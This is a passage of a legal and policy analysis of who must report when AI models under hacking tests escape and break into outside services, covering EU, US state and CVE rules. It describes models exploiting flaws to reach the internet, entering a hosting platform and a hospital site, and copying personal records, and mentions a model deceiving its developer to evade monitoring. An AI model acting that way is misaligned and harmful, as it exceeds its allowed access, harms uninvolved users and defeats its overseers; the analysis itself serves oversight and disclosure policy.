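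The decision to name a platform publicly should depend on whether people outside the case need to act. If the platform itself failed and the agents may have reached many users' data, the laboratory and the platform's owner should name it as soon as the owner has closed the way in. If one customer left an application open and the agents went no further, private messages to the customer and the platform are usually enough, and the public account can describe the kind of service without naming it. The platform can then identify itself if it wants to correct a rumour.

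Organization 1 falls between these cases. Its systems were apparently sound, but the agents' files sat in an account that strangers could download from. If the company's records show that nobody outside the incident downloaded them, naming it adds little. If somebody did, or if the records no longer exist, the people who use that account need a warning that includes the name, so that they know where to look.

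## What the law requires, and of whom

The law requires some of the notices that follow a break-in, and most of these go to governments. Nearly all the duties fall on the organisation whose product or service had the flaw, and far fewer on the laboratory whose model found it.

### Vendors

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. But since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting.

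A vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, listing the EU countries where it knows the product is available. Within 72 hours it must describe the product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and any steps users can take. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, and the authorities can ask for updates in the meantime.

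Vendors file these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the vendor's main EU country and normally to ENISA at the same time, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting duties. The CSIRT then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

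The vendor must also inform affected users, and sometimes all users, of the flaw and of what they can do about it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads this as a duty to warn people according to their risk, which need not mean a public announcement. If the vendor is too slow, a CSIRT may warn users itself.

Under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, the 24 hours start when an initial assessment gives the vendor a "reasonable degree of certainty". The guidance is non-binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the authorities to look to it. At launch, the platform didn't record when a vendor became aware of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Vendors therefore have to keep their own evidence, and a regulator may struggle to prove that a vendor started the count late.

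The duty extends to products that the vendor no longer supports. A company in JFrog's position would have to report attacks on a retired version of Artifactory even if it had no obligation to fix that version. However, ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a vendor need not report exploitation it already knew about before 11 September. Attacks on CVE-2026-82329 were public knowledge by 1 September, so JFrog probably didn't have to report them.

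A vendor that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour limit.

From December 2027, vendors will also have to publish information about a flaw once they have released a fix. If publishing would be too risky, they may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix. JFrog took 174 days to publish CVE-2026-65618, a delay that would be hard to justify under that rule.

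### Is a model under test a "malicious actor"?

Under the CRA, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. A model that breaks into a hosting platform clearly has no permission. But the laboratory running the test means the platform no harm, and it's doubtful that a model can be malicious in the legal sense.

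According to the act's preamble, vendors also shouldn't have to report flaws that people discover without malice during good-faith testing. The passage describes tests meant to make the system safer for its owner and users. A laboratory measuring its model's hacking ability has a different purpose, so the passage doesn't clearly cover a break-in by the model at another company. On the plain wording, a vendor probably has no duty to report a flaw that only a laboratory's model has used, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

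Whether a vendor must report may also change during an investigation. A vendor that sees an unknown intruder exploiting its product has good reason to assume malice and report within 24 hours. If the laboratory calls first and explains that the intruder was a model under test, the duty may no longer apply. A prompt warning could then leave governments knowing less than if the laboratory had said nothing. The vendor can avoid this by reporting voluntarily, which Addleshaw Goddard suggests when it's unclear how to classify an event.

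CISA has used a looser test for its catalogue of exploited flaws. The test requires evidence that an actor ran malicious code without the owner's permission, whatever the actor's motive. That could explain why CISA listed CVE-2026-66384, the cache flaw that OpenAI's agents used.

The CRA also requires vendors to report severe security incidents, with the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines and a final report a month later. An incident needn't be malicious to count, since the early warning must state whether the vendor suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The preamble links these incidents to the vendor's own development, production and maintenance, so a model that got into JFrog's build servers would probably trigger the duty, while one that broke into a customer's copy of Artifactory might not. The article itself is broader and includes incidents that could lead to malicious code running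 on a user's network, so a cautious vendor would report both kinds of break-in.

### Components and open-source projects

Article 13 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a finder to tell the vendor. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that identifies a flaw in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must share any fix it has written. Importers and distributors will have to tell the manufacturer about flaws in products they supply.

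Article 13 doesn't require customers to report flaws to a product's maker. OpenAI used Artifactory internally, so Article 13 wouldn't have required it to tell JFrog even if the rule had been in force. The rule would apply if, for example, a laboratory's model found a flaw in a library built into the laboratory's own desktop application. Even then, an application already on the market when the rule takes effect is exempt unless the laboratory substantially modifies it later.

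This rule could give maintainers more reports to handle. If 50 manufacturers use the same library and each identifies the same flaw, each has to report it. The fixes that manufacturers share should offset some of the extra work.

Unpaid maintainers generally don't have to report anything to governments, because the CRA doesn't treat open-source software as a commercial product if its makers earn nothing from it. Lighter duties apply to "stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards don't have to report until 11 December 2027, as ENISA clarified after its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) mentioned them alongside manufacturers without a separate start date. From then, they must report exploited flaws to the extent that they help develop the software, and they can't be fined.

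### Platform owners

The CRA mostly does not cover live services such as Hugging Face, because it excludes software that users only access remotely unless that software supports a product's functions. The EU's NIS2 directive on network security covers cloud services run by medium-sized or larger companies. These companies must report a significant incident to a national authority or CSIRT within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, then send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that notice.

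An incident is significant under NIS2 if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the service, or considerable damage to other people. A model's break-in could meet this definition whatever the laboratory intended. But the Commission's 2024 rules for cloud providers refer in several places to "suspectedly malicious" access. An owner who finds an unidentified intruder would suspect malice, but one who already knows it was a test might argue that the incident isn't significant, at least under those provisions.

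Data-breach law fits these cases better. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a breach to include unauthorised access to personal data, whether accidental or unlawful, so it doesn't matter why the model accessed the data. The organisation responsible for the data must tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A platform that only stores the data for a customer must inform the customer, who then has these duties.

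Other deadlines may apply to the same break-in. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for all these reports, but the definitions of an incident would still differ.

Every US state has a data-breach law. At the national level, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) provides for reporting cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but nobody has to report under the act until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026.

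CIRCIA's definition would suit an AI test better than the CRA's because it excludes hacking done in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. A platform that never asked for a test couldn't use that exclusion, but it would have to report only if it belonged to a critical sector and the incident was substantial.

### AI laboratories

California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" since 1 January 2026. They have 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

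- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

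The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare don't fit the first three kinds of incident in SB 53. The fourth could apply if a model hid what it was doing from the laboratory. It excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out, but that exclusion probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym measures hacking ability. The laboratory would still have to conclude that the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, a laboratory might therefore not have to report a model that openly broke into a hospital's website and copied private records.

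New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 could have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of serious harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the law's definition of an incident close to California's, so New York will receive reports of much the same events as California, but sooner.

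The EU's AI Act is more likely to cover a break-in. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a break-in in which a model copied personal data might qualify. A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines, including five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

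These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It's less certain how they apply to an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a laboratory relying on it would have to argue that an escaped test didn't count as real-world testing.

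### One break-in under all these laws

Suppose an American laboratory, large enough for all three AI laws to apply, runs its own copy of a Dutch vendor's package proxy. On Monday 1 March 2027, the laboratory's model exploits an unknown flaw in the proxy during a test and gets onto the internet. The next day, the model enters a German hosting platform and reads users' account records.

The platform confirms the intrusion at 9 a.m. on 3 March but doesn't know who was behind it. At 9 a.m. on 8 March the laboratory realises that its model was responsible. It chooses to tell the vendor, which confirms the report at 9 a.m. on 10 March.

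| Who tells whom | Latest time | Is it a legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform to German authorities under NIS2 | 4 March, 9 a.m.; fuller notice 6 March, 9 a.m. | Yes, if the incident is significant |
| Platform to data-protection authority | 6 March, 9 a.m. | Yes, unless users are unlikely to be at risk |
| Platform to affected users | Without undue delay | Yes, if the risk to them is high |
| Laboratory to New York | 11 March | Probably not, unless the model deceived the laboratory |
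| Laboratory to California | 23 March | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Laboratory to EU AI Office | 13 March under the voluntary code | Possibly |
| Laboratory to platform | No date | No |
| Laboratory to vendor | No date | No |
| Vendor to Dutch CSIRT and ENISA | 11 March, 9 a.m.; fuller notice 13 March, 9 a.m. | Only if the test counts as malicious exploitation |
| Vendor to its customers | No fixed date | Only on the same condition |

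None of these laws obliges the laboratory to tell the vendor. A contract between them might, and the laboratory may have promised to do so in its own disclosure policy. Otherwise the laboratory can stay silent, and the vendor's 24-hour period never starts because the vendor has no way to know that the flaw exists. The platform's reports wouldn't alert the vendor either, because the platform's staff saw an intruder in their own service and had no reason to look for a flaw in a proxy on the laboratory's machines.

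The laboratory could also report the flaw through a government. Article 15 of the CRA lets anyone report a flaw, an incident or a near miss to a CSIRT or ENISA. If the report concerns an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident, the CSIRT must pass it to the manufacturer without undue delay. Reporting doesn't by itself increase the laboratory's liability, but it gives no immunity from prosecution. In mid-October, ENISA's platform still didn't accept voluntary reports, so the laboratory would have to contact a CSIRT directly.

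Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring laboratories to tell the manufacturer about a flaw without undue delay, as distributors will have to from December 2027. Lawmakers would also need to require laboratories to warn the platform, since a proxy vendor can't cancel the platform's stolen passwords.

### Telling governments before there is a fix

Early notice to governments can help people who would otherwise get no warning. If national CSIRTs had known about the Artifactory token flaw in early July 2026, they could have advised hospitals or power companies to block the affected feature without making the flaw public.

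Critics object that vendors' reports create a central store of flaws that have no fix. In 2023, dozens of security specialists warned EU lawmakers in an open letter that governments might use the information for spying and that attackers might steal it. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) accepts that fast reports help defenders, but warns that a leak would turn them into "a shopping list for attackers".

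The CRA lets a CSIRT delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, for instance while the vendor and finder are still coordinating a fix. In rarer cases, even ENISA gets only an outline. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881*, published on 20 April 2026, sets the conditions for delay, which cover reports that are too sensitive to share, recipients who can't keep them secure, and a reporting platform that has failed or been hacked.

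The store is also less dangerous than it sounds, because vendors have to report only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, and the 72-hour notice describes the exploit only in general terms. A general description can still help an attacker, though less than it did in the August attacks on Artifactory, when attackers could also study the fix.

AI laboratories also hold long lists of unfixed flaws. Anthropic, for example, has thousands of findings with no known patch. If the worry is that someone will steal such a list, the laboratories' records need at least as much protection as ENISA's.

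Early notice is useful only if CSIRTs act on it. A report that sits in a government inbox for a week, or that a CSIRT is too ready to delay passing on, adds to the store of reports without warning anybody. By 11 September 2028, the Commission must assess how well the platform works and whether delays are keeping reports from other countries that need them. Figures on how many reports led to a warning before the vendor had a fix would make that assessment far more useful.

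### Who runs the CVE system

The US government pays for the CVE programme, and the non-profit MITRE runs it under contract. In 2025 uncertainty over that funding raised fears that the programme would stop.

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, reported in June on a proposed amendment to the American defence bill for 2027. The amendment would give CISA legal authority over the CVE programme, create a 15-member board to set policy, and require CISA and the standards agency NIST to draw up a modernisation plan. It would also expand the programme's formal mission to include adding details such as severity to CVE records.

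A legal footing would make the programme less dependent on one contract, which matters more as AI models find more flaws that need identifiers. It would also tie a system used worldwide more closely to one American agency. The board could reduce that risk if it included vendors, open-source maintainers and foreign governments.

Europe has been building its own capacity within the CVE system. ENISA is now a CVE "root", a body that appoints and oversees organisations authorised to assign CVE numbers. It appointed the Dutch company VulNow on 1 July, according to a later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). Japan's JPCERT/CC and Spain's INCIBE were roots before ENISA, so its role expands the existing arrangement. ENISA also runs a European vulnerability database. It will add flaws that vendors have reported under the CRA once a fix or workaround exists and the vendor agrees.

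Having more organisations assign numbers should shorten waits, but it also makes duplicates more likely. If a laboratory reports a flaw to a European vendor and to an American coordinator, each may assign a number unless they check with each other first. A customer searching for one number could then miss the patch listed under the other.
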